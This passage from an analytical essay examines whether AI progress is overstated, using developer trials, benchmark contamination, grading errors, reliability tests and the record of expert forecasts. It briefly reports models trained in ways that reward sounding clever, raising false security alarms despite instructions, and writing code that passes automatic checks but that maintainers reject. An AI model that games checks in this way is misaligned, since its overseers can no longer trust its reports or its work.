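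Heavy use doesn't prove that agents save time, because METR's developers kept using tools that slowed them down. A better sign is that OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for some kinds of help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

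Programmers can also report a real gain that makes more work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

### A newer test of perceived and actual savings

By May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, its own trial of 16 developers. *The efficiency-gain illusion*, an experiment published that month, made a similar comparison between groups, using tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others were randomly assigned to do them with or without a chatbot.

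| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easier tasks the chatbot made people ten seconds slower. As in METR's trial, people estimated the length of a task well but misjudged the effect of AI. In a further experiment, experience made this misjudgment worse. People who had just used the chatbot were more convinced that it saved time, and chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent among those who had worked alone.

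These results provide little evidence about jobs that take hours. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds, which is a long time to add to a one-minute task but negligible when an agent then works all afternoon.

### How much a personal impression is worth

Self-reports that overstate the gains from AI can still show a trend if they overstate them by the same factor each year. METR's survey respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, an increase of about half. The two trials suggest a similar change. If the original developers went from taking 19 per cent longer with AI to taking 18 per cent less time, AI's effect on their speed improved by a factor of 1.45. The agreement may be luck, since the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, and the second trial had the problems described above.

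The same figures show why one person's impression is weak evidence of either progress or stagnation. In the first trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, which is as large as the apparent improvement over the following year. A user who feels that AI has become much more helpful since last year, or no more helpful at all, could have that impression because their own error has changed.

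Measured outcomes avoid this problem, but they differ between fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including ones for the chess program Stockfish and for matrix multiplication. As of August, none showed a clear acceleration, despite much excitement about AI-driven optimisation. There was a clear acceleration in mathematical discoveries and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

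Trials of speed also do not measure what AI can do. METR's first trial timed experts who had AI tools available, on work they could already do quickly. An AI system could become able to write most of a feature and still save such an expert no time, if checking and finishing the code took as long as writing it. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence of this from several of the same projects, where agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a feature correctly but left out required tests and documentation. In the paper that reported the slowdown, the researchers called this "immense progress" over the AI of one or two years earlier.

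## When is the impression right and the measured trend misleading?

A company that builds its product on AI models can run each new model on the same work and compare the results, which few users do. The start-up ZeroPath did this in 2024 and early 2025, and its engineers saw far less improvement than the published scores implied.

### A start-up that gained little from better models

ZeroPath's product searches large code bases for security holes. Valentine (2025), one of the company's founders, writes in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped so much that the company's internal test started to saturate. A later update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the internal test or to the developers' ability to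 find new bugs. Valentine attributes the scanner's continued improvement to ordinary engineering.

Between June and December 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by almost 13 points, a gain that should have come with an almost sixfold increase in METR's time horizon. Most of the other founders Valentine spoke to had also seen models score impressively and then produce mediocre results.

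ZeroPath's work was a reasonable check on whether the gains were general. Public security tests mostly used isolated blocks of code or small web applications. In a real scan, the model has to navigate a code base too large to take in at once, work out what the application is supposed to protect, and understand it well enough to see where that protection fails.

Valentine posted the same essay on the forum LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. The essay and its readers' comments offer several explanations:

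| Possible explanation | What we would expect if it is right | Evidence in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers had leaked into training data | No gain on private questions | Against: on the search company Kagi's private questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and its predecessor 44% |
| Public tests contain short puzzles instead of long jobs | No gain on long tasks | Mixed: Claude 3.7 Sonnet got much further in a Pokémon video game than earlier versions |
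| ZeroPath's own test was too easy | Clear gains on a harder test | For: the test had started to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| ZeroPath's software suited older models | Gains after adapting it to each new model | Unclear: an engineer with similar results had not yet optimised the prompts for OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Training rewarded models for sounding clever | Many false alarms, even from models that find more bugs | For: models reported harmless code as dangerous despite instructions |
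| AI companies trained models little for security work | Gains in programming but not in security | Plausible, but nobody had measured it |

ZeroPath underestimated new models if the internal test was too easy or the software held them back. But an easy test would not explain why the developers found it no easier to discover new bugs. Valentine guessed that cheating by AI companies was only part of the answer, and the gain on Kagi's questions supports the idea that cheating was not the whole answer.

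The lull in this field did not last. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, who was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports and found many of them "really good". By May, AI scanners, including ZeroPath's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in cURL over eight to ten months. Better engineering may explain part of this improvement, as it did in 2024. Valentine was probably right about one product's recent past, but extrapolating from it would have produced a poor forecast.

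### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

A measure that overstates what AI can do may still show the right rate of progress. That depends on whether the error stays the same size as models improve. In this invented example, true capability rises by 10 index points a year:

| | Start | After one year | After two years | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 10 |
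| Measured, always 8 points too high | 138 | 148 | 158 | 10 |
| Measured, with an error that grows by 4 points a year | 130 | 144 | 158 | 14 |

Uncertainty in the human task times, which ErnestScribbler examined, mainly affects the level of METR's chart, whereas the growing gap that Naam describes would distort its trend.

### Leaked answers

Contamination raises a score when a model has memorised answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a fifth of a test's answers have leaked and models always get those questions right. A model that could solve half the questions unaided will score 60 per cent, and a later model that could solve 80 per cent will score 84. Both scores are too high, but the measured gain is 24 points instead of 30. A constant leak therefore makes progress look slower. If the leak grows enough between the two models, however, progress looks faster. For example, if no answers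 had leaked before the first model was trained, it would score 50 per cent and the measured gain would be 34 points.

A test's answers probably leak more as people discuss it online. *Against credulous AI hype* reports that memorisation is a major problem for SWE-Bench, the programming test that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from. It also describes an analysis in which models could beat humans on a standard test about X-rays without receiving any images. The models may not have memorised those answers, since a question's wording can give its answer away, but their scores were not evidence that they could read an X-ray.

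A Google DeepMind employee commented on Valentine's essay that the company has several defences against leaks and does not deliberately train on test answers. The employee still thought some contamination was quite possible, because papers and blog posts quote test questions without marking them as such.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make progress look slower than it is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score about 84 per cent, so the faulty key lowers strong models' scores and flattens the trend as they approach that ceiling. The errors can also help detect memorisation, because a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the key has probably seen the key.

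Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain most of the rise in scores. Scores also rose on Kagi's private questions, and Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests.

### Practising for the test

Even without a leak, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on problems that resemble the test. The Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company does "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning that it repeatedly changes a model and keeps the changes that raise its score. The employee suspected some overfitting, in which a model improves more on the test than on the work the test represents. The employee also thought that most benchmarks, apart from those for agents, no longer predicted usefulness well.

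This error affects the trend if developers put more effort into tests each year. WeirdML V2, the programming test with unusual conditions, may be an example. It was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures to show no acceleration.

Training for a kind of task can also make a model better at that task in practice. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), Newport raised this issue about Claude Mythos, which is known for finding software vulnerabilities. Newport suggested that early independent tests made the model look like a version of Claude Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks.

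An experiment described in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes it hard to believe that Mythos improved only on benchmarks. Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained two bugs Mythos had found in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. None of the models found either bug in any trial, and they mostly failed even when the researchers pointed to the right function. If Mythos had improved only on benchmarks, it should not have found bugs in real software that its predecessor missed. The comparison favours Mythos, because it uses only bugs that Mythos had already found. A fairer test would include bugs that other models had found first.

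### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming tests usually run a model's code and check the results. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that pass automatic checks, a rise in the pass rate from 30 to 60 per cent would mean a rise in acceptable changes from 15 to 30 per cent. The pass rate would be twice the share of acceptable changes, but both would have doubled. The trend would be wrong if the share rejected changed. Models would be improving faster than their pass rate if they learned to write proper documentation, and more slowly if they learned only to satisfy the checks.

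A grading error can grow as new models are released. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge of freelance work was too lenient with newer models, so a trend based on that judge alone would have overstated progress.

### Humanity's First Exam

Most published scores measure how often a model is right on one try. For someone who wants to rely on the model without checking, it is more useful to know how often it gets a question right on every try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

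The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had answered it incorrectly. At least three out of four people also had to answer the original correctly without tools, which typically took them a minute.

Each of 18 models then answered every question six times. The researchers used those answers to estimate the chance that a model would make no mistakes if it answered each of a group's four questions four times. For each question, they scored the chance of four correct answers as the share of the 15 possible sets of four attempts that contain no mistakes. If one of the six attempts is wrong, only 5 of those sets contain no mistakes, so the question scores a third. The group's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so a single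 mistake in 24 attempts cuts it from 100 to 33 per cent.

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on one try but averaged 86 per cent on the 16-answer measure. The table compares older and newer models from three companies. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model | One try, highest effort | All 16 right, highest effort | All 16 right, low effort |
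|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of being right each time, it would get all 16 answers right only 70 per cent of the time. It actually did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because most of its mistakes recurred on the same few questions. Users can learn to avoid such mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

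The results do not show that people are more reliable. On the original questions, a single person was right 90.8 per cent of the time, worse than the top five models' average on one try. Someone with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get all 16 answers right about a fifth of the time. People's mistakes probably recur too, but nobody gave people the repeated test.

The questions also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected ones that had already caused a failure. But the test does show that even the best models still get wrong some questions that take a person a minute, so the mistakes sceptics keep coming across are real.

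About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often a position, a direction or the number of objects. Extra reasoning did little to help on visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its 16-answer score on these rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, compared with a rise from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions. Someone who uses AI mainly to read charts and photographs could therefore see much less improvement than a programmer.

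Single-try scores clearly overstate how dependable models are, but they may not overstate progress. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the failure rate roughly halved on both measures, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent on a single try and from 50.3 to 26.3 per cent on the 16-answer measure. Agents may be different. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Rabanser, Kapoor and others in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy. If that finding is right, accuracy alone exaggerates how quickly agents are becoming dependable.

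### Scores from settings that users may never see

Developers tend to publish scores from a model's most thorough setting, while many people use a faster or cheaper one. In the last two columns of the table, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points at the highest effort but scored 6.6 points lower at low effort. The margins of error are about 4 to 7 points on each figure, so the decline may be due to chance, but a user of the low setting had no reason to notice an improvement. The newer model also reasoned less at low effort, using an average of 14 units of text per answer instead of 65.

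The other two pairs show the opposite, with larger gains at low effort. Gemini gained 4 points at high effort and 6 at low effort, while Claude gained 24 at high effort and 33 at low effort. The best settings raise scores for all three companies' models, but their effect on the trend varies. If companies reported results at both settings for each model, users could see which trend applied to them.

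### Work that needs judgement

Most tests of AI progress use tasks that a computer can score, because such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat. Those tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so researchers measure AI mainly where training works best. The scores can be accurate for those tasks and still overstate AI's abilities elsewhere. They can also overstate the general trend, and Epoch AI warns that this may be true of its own finding that progress has sped up.

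Kinniment and colleagues included some of the missing work in METR's November 2026 update. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, writes that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Accounts differ on how useful the designs were, so it is safer to conclude only that models were weaker at designing evaluations than at programming.

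Even a score of zero would be hard to interpret without knowing how many designs the staff judged and how often experienced researchers' own designs would meet the same standard. If none of ten designs succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent, but only about 3 per cent if none of a hundred did. The researchers' success rate matters because good evaluations are hard for people to design too.

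In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, with the collection of arguments introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). The collection contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026). A human rater scored each critique from 0 to 1 on overall quality and six other criteria, including clarity, correctness and how central its point is.

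A model scores the same critiques, and the test measures how far its ratings are from the human's. For a clearly written critique, overall quality counts for half of the error:

error = 0.5 × difference in overall quality + 0.2 × difference in (centrality × strength) + 0.3 × the other differences, with clarity and correctness weighted most

If the reference rater gives a critique 0.8 overall, the model gives it 0.5, and they agree on everything else, the model's error is 0.15. If the November test worked this way, models did worse than people because their ratings were further from the reference rater's. Some of that difference could be a matter of taste, because the reference is one person's opinion.

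METR has also seen weak judgement in longer work. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had succeeded at software tasks that no public model METR had tested could do. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. An agent that pursues the wrong goal may be of little use to a researcher, even if its code is excellent.

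These results support the sceptics' view of how good AI's judgement is now, but they show little about how fast it is improving, because one round of results cannot show a trend. The best earlier evidence on the trend comes from Kwa and colleagues, who found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically. Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and said that much more work was needed.

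### Results that no answer key contained

The most direct reply to the charge of memorisation is that AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Kelly and colleagues themselves contrast models' mistakes on easy questions with recent results in mathematics, including a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. No training data contained that proof. Lenient grading cannot explain such results either, because a program checks every step.

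But mathematical proofs are the clearest example of work that a computer can verify. They show that the gains in such work are real and extend far beyond the tests, but not that a model can choose a good research question or recognise a weak argument.

### Sound rankings and uncertain distances

According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. He thinks a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their absolute scores are unsound. If a test's errors affect all models about equally, the better model still comes out ahead. Kagi's private questions gave a ranking similar to those of better-known tests, as one would expect from this argument. The ranking can be wrong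 if one developer has practised for the test much more than another.

A correct ranking is enough to refute the claim that AI has stopped improving, but not the claim that it has slowed down. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that questions about speed need a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI. A small rise in a score might represent a huge gain in ability or almost none. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, Lewis writes, any success would be transformative, and raising the success rate further would matter much less.

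This objection also applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method cannot establish that the step from 150 to 160 is worth as much as the step from 140 to 150. Epoch AI's finding that progress has sped up therefore means that scores on the index are rising faster, and what that means in practice depends on what people can do with the models.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the gain in a unit that people already use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Giving everyone a model also avoids the trouble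 METR had with developers who refused to work without AI.

The pilot covers a single task, and a program's running time is easy to measure automatically. Repeating the pilot with a task that only people can judge, such as planning a study, would show whether the newer model saves as much time on that task.

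## How well have experts forecast AI progress?

Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress that give a number and a date. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can score those forecasts against what happened, which they can't do with an impression that AI is slowing down.

### The first contests

The longest-running source is a survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The first round's forecasts held up well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked twelve milestones that 352 researchers had forecast in 2016, such as AI writing a high-school history essay. The predicted dates were too early for six milestones and too late for the other six. The only result outside the researchers' 90 per cent confidence interval was that AI had not yet beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

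Forecasts made just before the boom in language models were much less accurate. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores up to four years ahead. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent a year later, but the score was 50.3 per cent. The S-curve explains only part of this error, because even in log-odds the score rose almost four times as much as they expected. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence later concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023.

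The Forecasting Research Institute held its first forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall.

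Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading comprehension test QuaLITY. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI results that occurred and specialists gave 24.6 per cent, so both groups had thought other results more likely.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

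The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is larger and more regular. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly, so the median expert on its panel is not the median AI researcher. Of the 277 experts who answered the survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists or research staff at think tanks.

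Panellists give a central estimate, which they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and estimates for less likely outcomes. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The institute reports the median for each group.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored these and other forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table combines Todd's figures with the panel's own:

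| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Most panellists below Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work AI assists, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
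| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error in the table is on FrontierMath. In the panel's first surveys, only 23 per cent of experts expected models to saturate this test by the end of 2030, and Todd expected a score of 97 per cent that year. Models came within three points of Todd's figure about four years early.

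Experts seem to have underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, though GPT-5.2's result is weaker evidence of this than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a score of 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent almost at once. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no earlier model had solved. With so few problems, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 per cent. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53 per cent, which is also well above the experts' forecast for 2030.

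Judging by their forecasts, most panellists probably assumed that time horizons would double about every seven months, the rate METR measured for 2019 to early 2025. The record at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and an increase to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies about that rate. A doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's prediction of 6.

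The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey in which the median expert expected AI to reach a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from there, which would take about ten months even at the old, slower rate, so the experts will be right only if progress slows sharply.

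Forecasts about AI use were closer. The share of work that AI assists rose from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 to 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, somewhat faster than most panellists expected. However, the median expert predicted that AI would assist 18 per cent of working hours in 2030. That would require a rise of about 2.5 percentage points a year, well above the recent pace, so the panel's forecasts may have been too low for 2025 and too high for 2030.

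### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

Another survey gathered people who already believed that AI was advancing quickly. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, to predict what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

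| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human reference is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
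| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, with one large underestimate and one modest overestimate. Their forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but OpenAI announced o3's score of 24 per cent while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score was already higher than earlier participants' median prediction for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement raised the overall median.

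The revenue forecasts were a clearer failure, partly because they started from an outdated figure. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from its true level of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Although the participants were unusually confident about the technology, they greatly underestimated demand for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

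### Mathematics

The worst forecasting error on record concerns mathematics. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers covered more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one.

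AI solved one 21 months later. The results of 2026 came in quick succession:

- In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, as The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports.
- On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three other problems of Erdős's. Quanta Magazine (2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of these problems, as saying that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".
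- In September, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe moving fluids.
- By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.
- By late November, there was a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

Sarma and colleagues note that survey wording can shift researchers' estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. Subtracting 15 years from the median of 2054 would still give 2039.

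People who followed the subject closely did not do much better. A June 2026 copy of *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a median forecast of December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the conditions are strict, requiring the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The expert panel had an easier question, which also counted substantial help from AI, and gave this a 60 per cent chance by 2040. In August 2026, after Astra's ten advances, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still described the Millennium problems as equally far out of reach for AI and humans.

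Todd, who had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent, attributes the error to underestimating how quickly models would master FrontierMath and overestimating the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many sceptics of benchmarks also expected a large gap, but in mathematics it turned out to be small.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such results. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

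### Forecasts that came too early

Prominent optimists have a poor record of their own. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known predictions, five of which it had settled by September 2026. One was right: an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were wrong:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline |
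|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Radiologists will be obsolete | 2021 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 |

Four misses out of five is a weak basis for a general judgement, because the site selects the most prominent predictions. Todd is more generous to company leaders, suggesting that anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Allowing that extra time would make a forecast about code correct, but not Hinton's, which was still wrong years after its deadline.

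Self-driving cars were also delayed by years. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The company's first service opened in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. Household robots may be late too, although the deadlines for the main forecasts have not passed. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites a panel from 2020 and 2021 that expected that, within ten years, machines would be able to take over 47 per cent of the time people spend washing dishes.

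Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about self-driving cars and too pessimistic about AI in mathematics. This may be because physical machines have to work in uncontrolled environments, and a car that fails once in a thousand journeys is dangerous, whereas a mathematician can discard 999 bad proofs and keep the good one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace of progress but underestimated revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At those rates, developments they had expected to take a year would take 16 to 18 months. The scenario put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around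 $65 billion.

Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This deserves as much credit as a correct benchmark forecast, because someone who expected AI to improve quickly could easily have expected mass unemployment to follow.

Political and cultural forecasts have fared worse. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) revisits *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, AI agents, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. But he also expected a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

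### Which forecasts get a score

Benchmark questions are easy to write and can usually be answered within a year or two, while questions about household robots, employment or artificial general intelligence may stay open for decades. Any early assessment of forecasters' accuracy will therefore rest largely on benchmarks, where forecasters have tended to underestimate progress.

Whether forecasters appear to have underestimated or overestimated AI progress can depend on which measures a review covers. An older review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined AI forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

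Timing creates a second bias, because forecasts that are too low can fail sooner than those that are too high. A forecast that the best score in 2030 will be 33 per cent fails as soon as a model does better, as happened with LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025, but a forecast of 90 per cent can't prove too high until 2030. Suppose that people make 100 such forecasts, half of them too low and half too high. If models pass 20 of the low ones within two years, a review at that point will count 20 underestimates and no overestimates.

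Todd's review in October 2026 has this problem because many of the forecasts run to the end of the year. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may prove too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and the time horizon will still be too low in December, because models have already passed them and a record cannot fall.

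AI Digest's survey avoids the timing problem because all its questions closed together at the end of 2025. Its forecasters also looked more accurate on benchmarks than those in the other surveys. This may be because they were unusually optimistic about AI, but part of the difference could come from counting misses only after every deadline had passed.

### Cotra's forecast of January 2026

Few people were better placed to forecast the time horizon than Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in that survey and later joined METR. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted what the longest time horizon at 50 per cent success would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

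Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress seemed faster, but it was unclear whether this would last, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that the result would be above 40. If Cotra had simply assumed a doubling every four months, the estimate would have been about 37 hours, near the top of the forecast range.

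Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Reaching 24 hours by the end of the year would then take only one doubling in ten months, far slower than anything in METR's data. On 5 March Cotra withdrew the January forecast as much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take about three doublings, or one every 3.3 months.

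Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, Cotra relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. Agents had also written a C compiler and carried out other well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra knew the trend, the data and the recent acceleration, but still underestimated progress by assuming a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd did the same in early 2025. This compromise is reasonable when nobody knows which trend will continue, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed, but it guarantees an underestimate if the faster trend lasts.

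It may never be clear how accurate the new forecast was. Cotra doubts that METR can create enough tasks to measure horizons of that length. She also wonders whether a time horizon still makes sense for tasks that long, because people can usually break a month's work into smaller jobs.

### What the better forecasters had in common

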